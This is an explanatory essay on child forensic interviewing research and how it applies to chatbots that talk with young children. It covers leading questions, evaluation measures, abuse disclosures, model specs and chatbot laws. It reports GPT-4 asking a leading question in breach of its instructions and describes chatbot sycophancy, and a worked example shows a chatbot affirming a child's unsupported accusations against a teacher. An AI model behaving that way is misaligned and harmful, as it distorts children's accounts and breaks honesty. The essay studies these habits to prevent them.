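Interviewers leave questions that add content until last because anything they introduce can affect the rest of the child's account. The protocol discourages suggestive questions at any point. After a focused question, an open prompt lets the child resume telling the story herself. But if she has just denied the event, an open prompt can draw out a false account, as the Mr. Science study showed.

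### What changes when interviewers follow it

In field trials in Israel, the United States, Britain and Canada, interviewers who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open prompts as they did without it, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive questions. Preschoolers made more than 80% of their first disclosures of sexual abuse in response to open prompts.

Even so, the protocol did not eliminate risky questions. *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol* (Brown, Lamb and colleagues, 2013) gives the mix of questions in one field study from each country. Open prompts made up 30% to 48% of questions, option-posing questions 18% to 26%, and suggestive questions 6% to 8%.

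These results mainly show that interviewers followed the script, which was an achievement because ordinary training had failed to change their behaviour. Lamb and his team compared four kinds of training and found that interviewers improved clearly only when they had the full script and kept attending monthly meetings to review recordings of their interviews. Those who took a single intensive course did little better than before. In a related study, interviewers used fewer open prompts and turned to focused questions sooner within six months after supervision and feedback ended.

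Interviewers outside such programmes may give up on open prompts quickly. *Question Types in Forensic Interviews of Children* (2025), a bibliography from the National Children's Advocacy Center, summarises a study in which interviewers typically gave a child one open prompt before resorting to other questions. Yet nearly 70% of general open prompts drew out relevant information, as did 83% of those that used the child's own words.

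### Whether the answers are more accurate

Investigators seldom know what happened to a child, so researchers studying real cases have to judge accuracy indirectly, such as by counting how often a child contradicts herself or comparing her account with a suspect's confession. *The accuracy of using open-ended questions in structured conversations with children* (2019), a systematic review, found only seven relevant studies. In the one that counted contradictions, open questions did better. Two others relied on confirmed cases and confessions, and only one of them found open questions more accurate. The review concluded that open questions seem to yield more credible information but that the evidence was not firm.

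Checking a child's account for contradictions or against a suspect's confession can mislead. A child who contradicts herself must be wrong at least once, but a child who repeats the same mistake looks reliable. A confession can confirm only the details that both the child and the suspect mention, which may be few.

Another difficulty is that interviewers turn to focused questions when the child has run out of things to say, so those questions tend to concern whatever she remembers least. Her answers to them would probably be less accurate even if the wording made no difference.

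Brown, Lamb and colleagues staged an event at school in which children aged five to seven dressed as pirates for a photographer, and interviewed 128 of them four to six weeks later. Open prompts produced more detailed answers than directive questions, and were less likely to produce errors than directive or yes/no questions. Most of what the children said was correct, and their errors mostly concerned minor details.

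The interviewers also asked about a class trip to a fire station that had never happened. They did not know this, and told each child that they had heard about the trip. Children who described the trip were less accurate about the pirate session.

In *Preserving the Past*, Brown, Lewis and Lamb (2015) measured the accuracy of answers to each type of question more closely. They taught a safety lesson at nine schools in north-west England, recorded it, and questioned some of the children for the first time six months later. The sample included children with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities. The table shows the share of details that were correct in those first interviews.

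| Type of question | Typically developing, aged 4–9 | Typically developing, aged 7–11 | Mild disability, aged 7–12 | Moderate disability, aged 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 92% | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| Open prompt using the child's words | 81% | 78% | 78% | 84% |
| Directive | 65% | 69% | 63% | 68% |
| Option-posing | 63% | 55% | 53% | 62% |

Accuracy fell in every group as the questions became more focused. Guessing would give the right answer to a simple yes/no question about half the time, so answers to option-posing questions may have been little better than guesses. But some of the decline probably occurred because interviewers chose their questions according to what each child had left out or left unclear. The pattern is therefore good evidence that an interviewer should trust what a child says freely more than the child's answer to a late yes/no question, but weaker evidence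 that asking about the same detail differently would make it less accurate.

### Ground rules, rapport and practice

Trials of a whole protocol cannot show which parts of it help. Ground rules are especially hard to assess because interviewers usually gave them together with the rest of the protocol. In the pirate study, every child heard the rules, whichever kind of preparation followed. In *Preserving the Past*, interviewers gave every child an example of each rule and a chance to try it out. So these experiments don't show which ages benefit from the rules or whether practice is necessary.

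Having children practise saying "I don't know" is a sensible precaution, since a five-year-old may accept that she can say it without recognising when she should. An interviewer could ask, "What is my dog's name?" and see whether the child guesses. Telling children the rule without practice may help as little as the warnings about tricky questions that Hritz and Ceci reviewed.

Practice in telling a story has better evidence behind it. Brown, Lamb and colleagues prepared children for an interview in three ways. One group only chatted in response to open prompts, a second also described their day in response to open prompts, and a third described their day by answering directive and yes/no questions. Children who had practised with open prompts gave the fullest answers about the pirate session. Those who had practised with directive and yes/no questions were the least accurate if the interviewer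 asked about the false trip first. A few minutes of such questions may teach children that they are expected to give short answers, whether or not they know them.

The benefits of rapport are less certain. *Meta analysis of the effects of two interviewing practices on children's disclosures* pooled nine studies of rapport-building and supportive interviewing and found a medium overall effect. But *Developing Rapport with Children in Forensic Interviews* (2015), a systematic review of experiments, judged the scientific basis to be weak, even for defining rapport. In *Rapport building in multiple interviews of children*, a preliminary chat about neutral topics made no significant difference to the recall or well-being of 107 children. However, the interviewers were friendly with or without the chat, and the children had nothing distressing to report; children who do may need more time.

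Some field studies found that children said less about the event under investigation when the rapport stage was longer. The longer stage may have tired them, or interviewers may have spent more time on rapport with children who were already reluctant to talk.

### False information after a good interview

A well-conducted interview does not necessarily protect a child from false information she hears afterwards. Otgaar, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate Interviewing Increases Children's Suggestibility in the Short-term*, showed children aged 5 to 10 an eight-minute clip from a Pink Panther film in which a burglar steals a diamond. A researcher then interviewed 27 of them with a version of the NICHD protocol, while another 27 played a game. Both groups then heard a recorded summary of the film that contained five false details. On a multiple-choice test immediately afterwards, the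 interviewed children chose an average of 2.41 of the five false details, compared with 1.52 for the others.

Each question offered three answers, so a child who guessed every time would have chosen about 1.67 false details. The children who had played a game chose close to that number, so they may have learned little from the summary. One explanation is that recalling the film made the interviewed children pay closer attention to the summary, including its mistakes. Another is that a memory is easier to alter for a while after someone has recalled it. The test could not show whether the children's memories had changed or whether they just trusted the summary.

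The effect did not appear when different children heard the summary and took the test a week after the film. The interviewed children chose no more false details than the others, and they gave more correct answers to the same five questions (1.94 compared with 1.23). The groups were small and came from one school, so these results need repeating, but they suggest that just after an interview is a bad time for an adult to offer their own version of events, as a parent might on the way home.

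An early interview seems to help over a longer period. In *Preserving the Past*, some children had interviews one week and six months after the safety lesson. At six months they gave an average of 75 details, compared with 63 from children who had no earlier interview. Their accounts were also more accurate (80% compared with 74%), and they answered slightly more of the suggestive questions correctly (52% compared with 47%). Their first interview had ended with suggestive questions, some of them misleading, so its benefits outweighed any harm from those questions.

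### Children who say little

In interviews with alleged victims of abuse, Lamb and colleagues found that children as young as four gave almost half of their information in response to open prompts. This was about the same share as older children, although the younger children said less overall. The finding contradicts the argument of some practitioners that open prompts are useless with young children, who give short answers to them.

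The prompt "Tell me what happened" may be too broad for a four-year-old, who can say more if the interviewer asks about something she has already mentioned. At every age, prompts about actions, such as "Tell me more about the touching", worked better than prompts about people or objects. Asking what happened between two points in time helped only from about age eight, probably because younger children have a weaker grasp of time.

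Open prompts work less well with very young children, however. Brown, Lamb and colleagues cite a study in which the protocol worked best with three- and four-year-olds when interviewers relied heavily on directive questions. These questions don't introduce events the child hasn't mentioned, but they can still invite guesses. Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing* notes that a child is more likely to guess when she knows what kind of answer would fit. She can guess the colour of a man's car by naming any colour she knows, but she may not know the name of any car model.

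The protocol also does little for a child who remembers what happened but does not want to talk. More than a third of suspected victims did not report abuse in formal interviews, sometimes despite clear evidence that it had happened. An interviewer who responds with leading questions may get a true disclosure but will find it hard to tell from a false one.

### Robots that ask the questions

A robot can follow a script without nodding when a child gives an expected answer. Wood, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2013), in *Robot-Mediated Interviews*, saw this as a possible advantage, since even trained people struggle to control their expressions when a child describes something upsetting. They tested the idea with Kaspar, a child-sized robot with a simplified face. A hidden researcher chose its phrases and movements by pressing keys. They wanted to give human interviewers a tool to speak through,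 not to replace them.

A robot called Kaspar and a man each interviewed 21 children aged seven to nine about a talent event at their school, with a week between the two interviews. About half the children met the robot first. Both interviewers followed British police guidance, starting with neutral topics and asking the children to describe the event freely before asking any specific questions. The children behaved much the same with each interviewer. The clearest differences were in how long the interviews lasted, where the children looked and how quickly the interviewer responded.

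So primary-school children can take a robot seriously as an interviewer. Unlike the Mississippi State experiments, the study did not test whether bad questions from the robot would have misled them. A person chose every phrase Kaspar spoke, so its interviews provide little evidence about machines that compose their own.

### Language models that write the questions

*Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, a 2025 study by Yongjie Sun, Pekka Santtila and colleagues, tested a chatbot's questions on real children. Seventy-eight children aged six to eight watched a video of up to 90 seconds in which a man and a child played a game. The video included harmless actions that might look suspicious in another setting, such as taking photographs. University students then questioned 38 children by video call. For the other 40, a researcher typed each answer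 into ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and read its next question aloud.

The students and the model had almost the same instructions, which included trying always to use open questions. The table shows what they asked.

| Type of question | Language model (435 questions) | Untrained adults (872 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Directive | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| Closed (yes/no or a choice of answers) | 63.0% | 57.7% |
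| Several questions at once | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Repeated | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Unrelated to the video | 0.5% | 9.3% |

The model asked only one open question in 40 interviews, and both it and the students did badly by the standards of the NICHD protocol. Sun and colleagues still concluded that the model was competent at following best practice, because they counted directive questions as recommended and the model asked these slightly more often than the students did.

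The children gave the model an average of 8.5 different correct details and the students 7.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model asked about 11 questions per child, compared with 23 for the students, so it obtained nearly twice as many correct details per question. Some of that advantage may come from stopping early, since the first few questions about a short video probably yield the most. Children who answered the model's questions also gave about 40% fewer false details, but the rate per question was not significantly different, so the model's main advantage may have been that it gave the children fewer chances to make mistakes.

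The study cannot show how often either interviewer asked leading questions, because its coding scheme had no separate category for them. "Did he wear a hat?" and "He touched her, didn't he?" would both have counted as closed questions. The children were also cooperative and answered straight after watching, so they had little time to forget.

Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, tested a newer model, GPT-4, and found that its performance depended heavily on the task. When it read 100 excerpts from real interviews and wrote the next question for each, 67.8% of its questions were open prompts, compared with 5.4% for psychologists recruited online. The psychologists had read the guidelines once before starting and could not look back at them, which gave the model an advantage.

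GPT-4 did much worse in live conversation. It held 16 interviews with simulated children, whose answers followed rules based on research with real children. The simulated children often said "I don't know" or changed the subject. The table compares the model with untrained students and with psychologists and police officers who had received feedback on practice interviews.

| Average per interview | GPT-4 | Untrained students | Professionals after feedback |
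|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended questions | 8.7 | 8.1 | 18.8 |
| Other questions | 17.7 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Relevant details obtained (out of 9) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Wrong details obtained | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

GPT-4's low number of wrong details is less impressive than it looks, because the model often followed the simulated child onto a harmless subject and stayed there, which left little opportunity to elicit a false accusation. When one simulated child mentioned the film *Madagascar*, for example, the conversation moved on to penguins.

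GPT-4 sometimes also asked about the suspected abuse far too directly. In one interview, it asked a simulated child whether the teacher ever touched her during football, although its instructions forbade leading questions. It had been given a summary of the suspicions beforehand, like some of the human interviewers in earlier experiments. GPT-4 could write good questions, but it did not do so consistently during a conversation.

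Real children may still find a model easy to talk to. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) describes two experiments. In the first, children talked more when a model rather than a person wrote the rapport questions, and they then answered standard questions about a staged event more accurately. In the second, all the children had the same rapport stage, and either a model or a trained person wrote the questions about the event. The model used fewer open prompts. Each of its questions brought out more correct details, but also more errors about the central parts of the event. Whether a person or an avatar asked the questions made no significant difference.

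GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and current models may follow an interview script more reliably. Researchers can now check this without coding every question by hand. *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony* (2025) reports that a trained language model sorted interviewers' questions into open prompts, "wh-" questions and option-posing questions with 98% agreement with human coders, after the researchers corrected mistakes in the human codes. However, its categories did not include suggestive questions.

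## How a chatbot should question, agree with and correct a child

Forensic interviewers need a full and accurate account, so they work through the NICHD protocol until they have one. A chatbot talking to a child about her day can leave gaps in her story, so it rarely has a good reason to ask the option-posing questions that interviewers save for last. Interview research is still useful to chatbot designers because it shows which habits mislead children and what a speaker can do instead.

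### Eight habits and their replacements

The table applies that research to the lost hat. The evidence column shows how directly researchers have tested whether each habit produces false reports. "Children" refers to experiments in which people questioned or influenced children, since nobody appears to have tested a misleading chatbot on children. "Adults and AI" refers to the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, whose chatbot combined several of the habits. "Inferred" means the case rests on interview records or related findings.

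| Habit | Parallel in interviews | Evidence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposing: "Why did Leo take your hat?" | Asking how Sam Stone felt when he got the bear dirty | Children; adults and AI | Ask about what she has said: "Tell me about losing your hat." |
| Suggesting an answer: "Did somebody take it?" | Yes/no questions about the science show | Children | "Where did you last have it on?" |
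| Asking again after an answer: "Are you sure he didn't?" | Asking Wee Care children again after a denial | Children, though the second question was usually more suggestive | Accept the answer |
| Praising the content: "You're right, that was mean of him" | Rewarding accusations | Children; adults and AI | Thank her for telling, whatever she says |
| Restating with an added detail: "So Leo was there when somebody took it" | Changing a child's words in abuse interviews | Inferred | Repeat her exact words or none |
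| Inviting speculation about real people: "Why would Leo do that?" | Asking how Kelly might hurt someone with a spoon | Children, for imagined events; inferred for motives | "I don't know. You could ask him." |
| Citing what "everyone" thinks: "Most kids would say he took it" | Telling children what others had reported | Children, for simple judgements; adults and AI | Leave other people's opinions out |
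| Recalling a guess as fact: "Has Leo given your hat back?" | Telling a Wee Care girl that she had earlier accused Kelly | Inferred | Let her raise it, or call it her guess |

Developers should first address presupposing questions and praise for particular answers. Both have misled children in controlled experiments, and both are easy to replace. For example, "Tell me about losing your hat" is as short and warm as the question about Leo.

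The last habit has the least evidence behind it, but chatbots that store notes about their users may be especially prone to it. A safe note would record who made the claim, how sure that person was and whether the chatbot suggested it first.

Some replacements for leading questions and constant agreement do harm when used at the wrong time. "Tell me about it" works well after a child has reported something, but in the Mr. Science study it drew false descriptions from children who had just denied an event. After a child says "no", the chatbot should drop the subject. Training against sycophancy could also make a chatbot challenge its users more often. That is appropriate when a child makes a general factual claim, such as one about whales, but not when she describes her own experience, such as where she left her hat.

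### One conversation, two versions

Suppose a seven-year-old tells a chatbot, "My teacher was weird today." Nobody has told the chatbot that the teacher had lost her voice, whispered all morning and asked the class to be quiet so that they could hear the story.

In the first version, the chatbot asks, "Oh no, was she mean to you?" This is option-posing, because it names a possibility that the girl has not mentioned. She types "a bit", perhaps because that is easier than saying no. The chatbot says it is sorry that her teacher was mean and asks, "What did she shout at you?" That is suggestive, since nobody has mentioned shouting. The girl answers truthfully that the teacher told them to be quiet. The chatbot then asks, "Why do you think she picks on you?", which is also suggestive and invites her to speculate. She says that her teacher doesn't like her. The chatbot replies that this makes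 sense and asks, "Is she like that with the other kids too?" This is suggestive because it treats the bullying as a fact.

The girl has reported only one thing she witnessed, and it was true. The chatbot's questions made it seem like evidence that her teacher dislikes her, much as interviewers changed what children thought Chester was doing with his dolls.

In the second version, the chatbot asks, "What was weird about it?" This is a directive question, because it asks for more about something the girl has said. She answers that her teacher was whispering. The chatbot then uses an open prompt built from her words: "You said she was whispering. Tell me more about that." The girl explains that everyone had to be really quiet to hear the story, and asks why her teacher was whispering. The chatbot says it doesn't know, because it wasn't there, and that she could ask her teacher tomorrow. Then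 it asks another directive question, "Which story did she read?", and they talk about the book.

The chatbot could have guessed correctly that the reason was a sore throat, but the same habit of guessing could have led it to say that her teacher was angry, and the girl could not have told which guess was right. If she presses for a reason, the chatbot can mention several harmless ones, such as a sore throat or a class next door taking a test, and tell her that these are only guesses.

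### Scoring a chatbot's conversations

An evaluator could compare chatbots on three measures:

- share of leading questions = suggestive questions ÷ all questions
- share of unsupported claims confirmed = claims the chatbot affirms without grounds ÷ all the child's claims for which it has only her word
- share of correct answers held = answers still correct after a fixed number of objections ÷ answers correct at first

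| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 3 |
| Unsupported claims confirmed | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 of 2 |
| Correct answers held | Not tested | Not tested |

In the first version, the girl said that her teacher was a bit mean, told the class to be quiet and doesn't like her. The chatbot affirmed that the teacher was a bit mean and that she doesn't like the girl. In the second version, it presented the whispering as something the girl had said ("You said...") and didn't affirm any claim.

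In these counts, a detail should be treated as the child's only if she mentioned it before the chatbot did. Otherwise the question about the other kids would be wrongly classed as directive, because the girl had already gone along with the idea that her teacher picks on her. A reader of the Wee Care transcripts could make the same mistake about the fork.

Sympathy is harder to score because it can imply agreement with a claim. "That sounds like a strange morning" accepts the girl's feeling without agreeing that her teacher was mean, while "I'm sorry she was mean" accepts the feeling and the claim. One way to settle doubtful cases is to send the chatbot the opposite claim, that her teacher was nice, and see whether it replies as warmly.

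The third measure needs its own set of questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 46 of 50 factual questions correctly and still gives 37 of those correct answers after a simulated child has objected five times. It has kept 80% of its correct answers. A chatbot that never changed its answer would score 100%, so the evaluator also needs cases in which the child knows the facts and the chatbot doesn't, such as "no, I left it on the bus". The evaluator should count how often the chatbot accepts these corrections.

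Even if a chatbot rarely asks leading questions, a child can still be likely to meet one in a conversation. If 5% of its questions are leading and it asks 20 in a conversation, the chance of at least one is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Evaluators should also report the share of conversations that contain a leading question. With a sample of 400 questions, a measured rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The margin would be somewhat wider in practice because questions from the same conversation tend to be similar. Evaluators also need to check that the chatbot is still useful, since one that asked nothing and confirmed nothing would make no errors on the first two measures.

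### False facts and make-believe

If a child says that whales are fish, the chatbot has good grounds to disagree, and staying neutral would leave her mistaken. It should tell her that whales are mammals, give a reason, and suggest looking for the blowhole in a picture. It should state this plainly rather than ask "Whales are really mammals, aren't they?", which could lead her to say "yes" without believing it.

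If the child objects, the chatbot can ask why, answer her point and keep to the correct answer. It should give her a good reason and a way to check it rather than try to wear her down. The robot in the Swedish geometry experiment talked half of its pupils into a wrong solution by continuing to argue, so a child who gives in has not necessarily understood anything.

Tutoring complicates the rule against leading questions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a Study Mode that uses guiding questions to take pupils through a problem step by step. The question "What do you get if you take 3 from both sides?" assumes that this is the right step, so a forensic interviewer might call it leading. It does little harm, because the chatbot can work out the algebra and the pupil can check the result in the original equation. When a question assumes something about a pupil's morning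 at school, the chatbot can't work out whether the assumption is true, and the pupil has no comparable way to check it.

Pretend play needs no correction. When a child says that her toy dragon lives in a volcano, the chatbot can ask what it eats for breakfast and invent a rival dragon. Interviewers avoid pretending because they need to know what really happened, but a chatbot playing a game about a dragon doesn't. Pretending becomes risky when it involves real people, since it may have helped lead the preschoolers in Bruck and colleagues' study to agree that made-up events had happened. A chatbot can easily avoid this risk by making the thief in a story a pirate rather than a real person such as Leo.

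When a child pauses a pretend game to ask whether something is true, the chatbot should pause it too and answer truthfully: "In our story, yes. Real cats don't live under the sea." It should be equally honest when a child sincerely asks about the chatbot itself, because many young children are unsure what they are talking to. *Risks and Consequences of Children’s Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker) cites a 2021 study of children aged 6 to 10 in which 46% believed that AI assistants could think and 65% believed that one could be a friend. The study concerned a voice assistant much simpler than today's chatbots.

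### Moral, religious and political questions

A child who asks whether God exists, or whether eating meat is wrong, can't settle the question from memory and often can't look up the answer in a book. Sun and Yu found that six-year-olds shifted their opinions of faces toward those of a group, and many opinions about right and wrong may shift as easily. The chatbot should therefore neither echo the child's view nor press its own. It can tell her what different people believe and why, and suggest that she talk to her family about it.

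This approach has limits. Some questions only sound contested. If a child says that it is fine to hit a boy because he is small, the chatbot should say that hitting him is wrong and explain how being hit feels. Other questions mix a factual claim with a value judgement. If a child says "My grandad says girls can't do maths", the chatbot can correct the claim by pointing out that many mathematicians are women, without judging the grandad.

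On religion and politics, referring a child to her family is a better default for a chatbot than taking a side, even though it favours whatever her family believes. Parents are accountable for what they teach, and their child can see them change their minds or argue with other relatives. A chatbot that took a side would give the same opinion to millions of children.

### A possible disclosure of abuse

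"My teacher was weird today" could also be a child's first attempt to report something serious. In the second version of the conversation, the chatbot asks "What was weird about it?", which lets her report it without steering her toward meanness, whispering or anything else. In the first version, a real disclosure would have been mixed with the chatbot's suggestions.

Suppose she says instead that her uncle does something she has to keep secret. The chatbot should thank her for telling it and offer one open prompt, such as "You can tell me what happened, if you want to." If her answer suggests that someone may be hurting her, it should stop asking about the event. It does not need details of who did what or how often, and each further question could contaminate an account that an investigator will need. It should not name any acts or ask whether she is sure. In the Los Angeles interviews,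 repeated doubt of that kind was one of the pressures children described before they recanted.

The chatbot should ask one focused question, which is whether she is safe now. If she isn't, it should help her reach emergency services. Otherwise it should help her choose an adult to tell, such as a teacher or a school nurse, and give her the number of a children's helpline. It shouldn't automatically reply "Tell your mum or dad", because the accused in the Los Angeles cases was a relative whenever the records named him.

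The chatbot also should not promise to keep her secret. Radesky and colleagues report that 41% of the children in the 2021 study thought they could trust an AI assistant with a secret. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that need extra care with teenagers.

Saying too little is also a risk. More than a third of suspected victims did not report abuse in formal interviews, so a child who starts to tell a chatbot and gets only a helpline number may not try again. This is why the chatbot should offer an open prompt. Half of the early Wee Care investigators' first interviews went unrecorded, whereas a chatbot's transcript can show exactly which details came from the child.

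An automatic alert is harder to design. In limited high-risk situations, OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's, and it is adding notifications about eating disorders. If a child described abuse at home, the same kind of alert could reach the abuser.

### Users whose age is unknown

OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the kinds of questions they ask, but it does not verify ages, according to ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026). When the company is unsure, it says it applies the under-18 version and lets adults prove their age.

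Such estimates mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults. Suppose a system recognises 90% of minors and mistakes 10% of adults for minors. If 100 of its 1,000 users were minors, it would put 90 minors and 90 adults in the children's version, so half of the people under the restrictions would be adults. The other 10 minors would be left in the adult version without extra protection.

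This matters less for the habits in the table than for other protections. A chatbot can avoid assuming that Leo took a hat without knowing the user's age, and an adult loses little when it declines to confirm something it cannot know. Age matters more for how simply the chatbot should write and whom it should suggest telling about abuse. For those decisions, it can estimate age from the conversation. Someone who writes about her teacher and her lost hat is probably a child, even if the account says otherwise.

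### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) already allowed some rules to vary with a user's age. That December, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which put safety ahead of other goals and direct teenagers toward people they trust offline. In August 2026, with ChatGPT for Teens, it added that the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

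These additions mostly concern dangerous subjects and attachment. A content filter would probably let through a leading question such as "Why do you think she picks on you?", because it is not romantic or violent and it sounds caring. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers other companies ready-made filter policies in six categories, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. Mathilde Cerioli of everyone.AI, which advised on the policies, called content policies a first step toward work on how a model's behaviour affects young people over time. Her organisation has drafted a separate behaviour policy that focuses on risks such as exclusivity and overreliance.

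The Model Spec's general rules come closer to covering this case, and they apply to teenagers as well as adults. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises them around five values, including honesty. A model that confirms an accusation it knows nothing about is hardly being honest. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new text also has several pages on remembered context, where OpenAI tells the model to adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it. That could help stop the model from treating an earlier guess about Leo as fact. But the whispering teacher would be a better example than many of the Spec's new ones, which Mowshowitz complains have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

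OpenAI has also begun to publish tests of how its models treat under-18s. The tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. Evaluators could add the three measures above to tests like these without much difficulty.

The teen rules also leave a gap for children under 13, the group that most of the research studies. OpenAI's age system looks for users under 18, so a seven-year-old it detects would presumably get a product meant for teenagers. Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude and is developing a way to detect them, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT*.

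### What the laws require

Sixteen American states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Many of the bills follow California's SB 243, passed in 2025, which requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. They must also tell users known to be minors that they are not human and remind them every three hours to take a break. The law bans sexually explicit material for those users. None of these requirements would change the conversation about the teacher. The law also exempts smart speakers, which preschoolers can use before they can type.

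New York has gone much further, with a law that bans a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with under-18s. The governor signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law bans "flattery or sycophancy" (Popular AI, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, 2026). It also bans giving personal opinions and using something a child confided earlier (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026), as well as pretending to be a child's friend (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026).

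The New York law addresses two of the eight habits fairly directly: praise for content and the recall of earlier guesses. These writers' categories concern approval and attachment more than the wording of questions, so a chatbot could stop flattering a child and still ask her what her teacher shouted, which assumes that the teacher shouted.

The law covers more than products sold as companions. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), it applies to any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language, except tools that serve only a narrow purpose such as customer service. It protects known minors and users whose age the company has not checked. The state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that courts could also order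 a company to shut a chatbot down or destroy data.

Popular AI asks where ordinary encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. Supporting a child is different from approving of her answer, so a workable test is whether the chatbot would have been as warm if she had said the opposite. It is uncertain whether regulators will use such a specific test. JCOTS points out that states generally have no technical agency to clarify vague terms in such laws, and that attorneys general have many other consumer problems to pursue.

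California took a different approach in September 2026. Levy reports that developers there must assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Another of the state's new measures limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). An audit addresses leading questions better than a ban does, because the harm comes from how often a chatbot asks them, and no single question justifies a lawsuit.

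### Whether careful chatbots make poor company

A child who announces that she has made the swimming team wants a warmer reply than "Tell me more about that." Teachers praise and tease their pupils and take sides against bullies, and a chatbot that responded to everything with the same mild interest could be a dull teacher and a poor friend. Children might also leave it for an app that flatters them. The adults in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic replies.

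Much of this objection goes away if the norms apply only to claims the chatbot cannot check about what happened or about other people's motives. The chatbot can still be excited about dinosaurs, tell a child that her poem has a good last line or say that hitting is wrong. The norms should also let it say "Well done!" to the swimmer. It cannot know that she made the team, so the second measure would count this as an error, but nobody is harmed if she made it up. Evaluators should separately score claims that blame someone or could lead the child to act.

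Part of the objection still holds. A girl who says that her best friend was horrible to her may want an ally, and a human friend would agree at once. The chatbot can say that it sounds like a miserable lunchtime, but it should not join in against the friend, and she may find that unsatisfying. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what a chatbot is for. Radesky and colleagues argue that rapport with a child should serve a specific purpose, such as tutoring, and should never build attachment for its own sake. On that view, the chatbot is working as it should, even if it makes a mediocre best friend. People who hope that chatbots will comfort lonely children will see a loss, and no study described here has measured how large it is.

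### Three positions on children's access

One position is that the same norms should apply to everyone. Chatbots misled adults in Chan's study and made adults more self-righteous in Cheng's. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among both adults and minors, and one of its options is a default model with limited sycophancy for all users. Another is to have users opt in to features such as follow-on questions, which would give a chatbot fewer chances to ask leading ones. Common norms also protect children whom an age check misses.

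The drawback is that adults have good uses for some of these habits. A manager may want a chatbot to speculate about why a colleague resigned, and a novelist may want it to agree that the butler is the murderer. Making the norms defaults that an adult can switch off would remove most of this drawback, but a child using an adult's account would then lose some of the protection.

A separate mode for minors allows stricter rules without imposing them on adults. It can use simpler language and handle disclosures differently, and parents can adjust it. OpenAI has chosen this approach, and its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told the Associated Press that the company wants to avoid both talking down to teenagers and exposing them to unsuitable material. But the value of a separate mode depends on how accurately the system identifies minors, and better age checks usually require collecting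 more data, including from children. JCOTS also warns that minors are not all alike, and a mode designed for 16-year-olds may be little better for a seven-year-old than the adult version.

The most restrictive position is that children should have no open-ended chat. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification. Radesky and colleagues do not propose a ban, but suggest that families use parental controls to keep children from installing social AI apps. The case for waiting is that nobody has shown these products to be safe for young children, and the experiments that could show it are hard to run ethically. This argument is strong for preschoolers, who are the most suggestible and have the least use for a general chatbot.

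The case for a ban weakens as children get older. Racquel Gibson, a high school maths teacher quoted by OpenAI, says that some students have nobody at home to help when they get stuck. A ban on companions would also leave general assistants available, and JCOTS sees no meaningful difference between the two, because people use both for company. Children who lie about their age to get round a ban would use the adult version, where only the norms that apply to everyone would protect them.

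The three positions can be combined by age and by habit. Companies already have a reason to do this under New York's law, since they must either drop the banned features for everyone or check who is an adult. Rules against planting and confirming unsupported claims work best as defaults for all users, because they place little burden on adults and don't depend on guessing anyone's age. Rules about disclosures and parental controls need a separate mode. For the youngest children, a reading tutor or story-maker that keeps to its subject would offer much of the benefit with far fewer occasions to ask about Leo.
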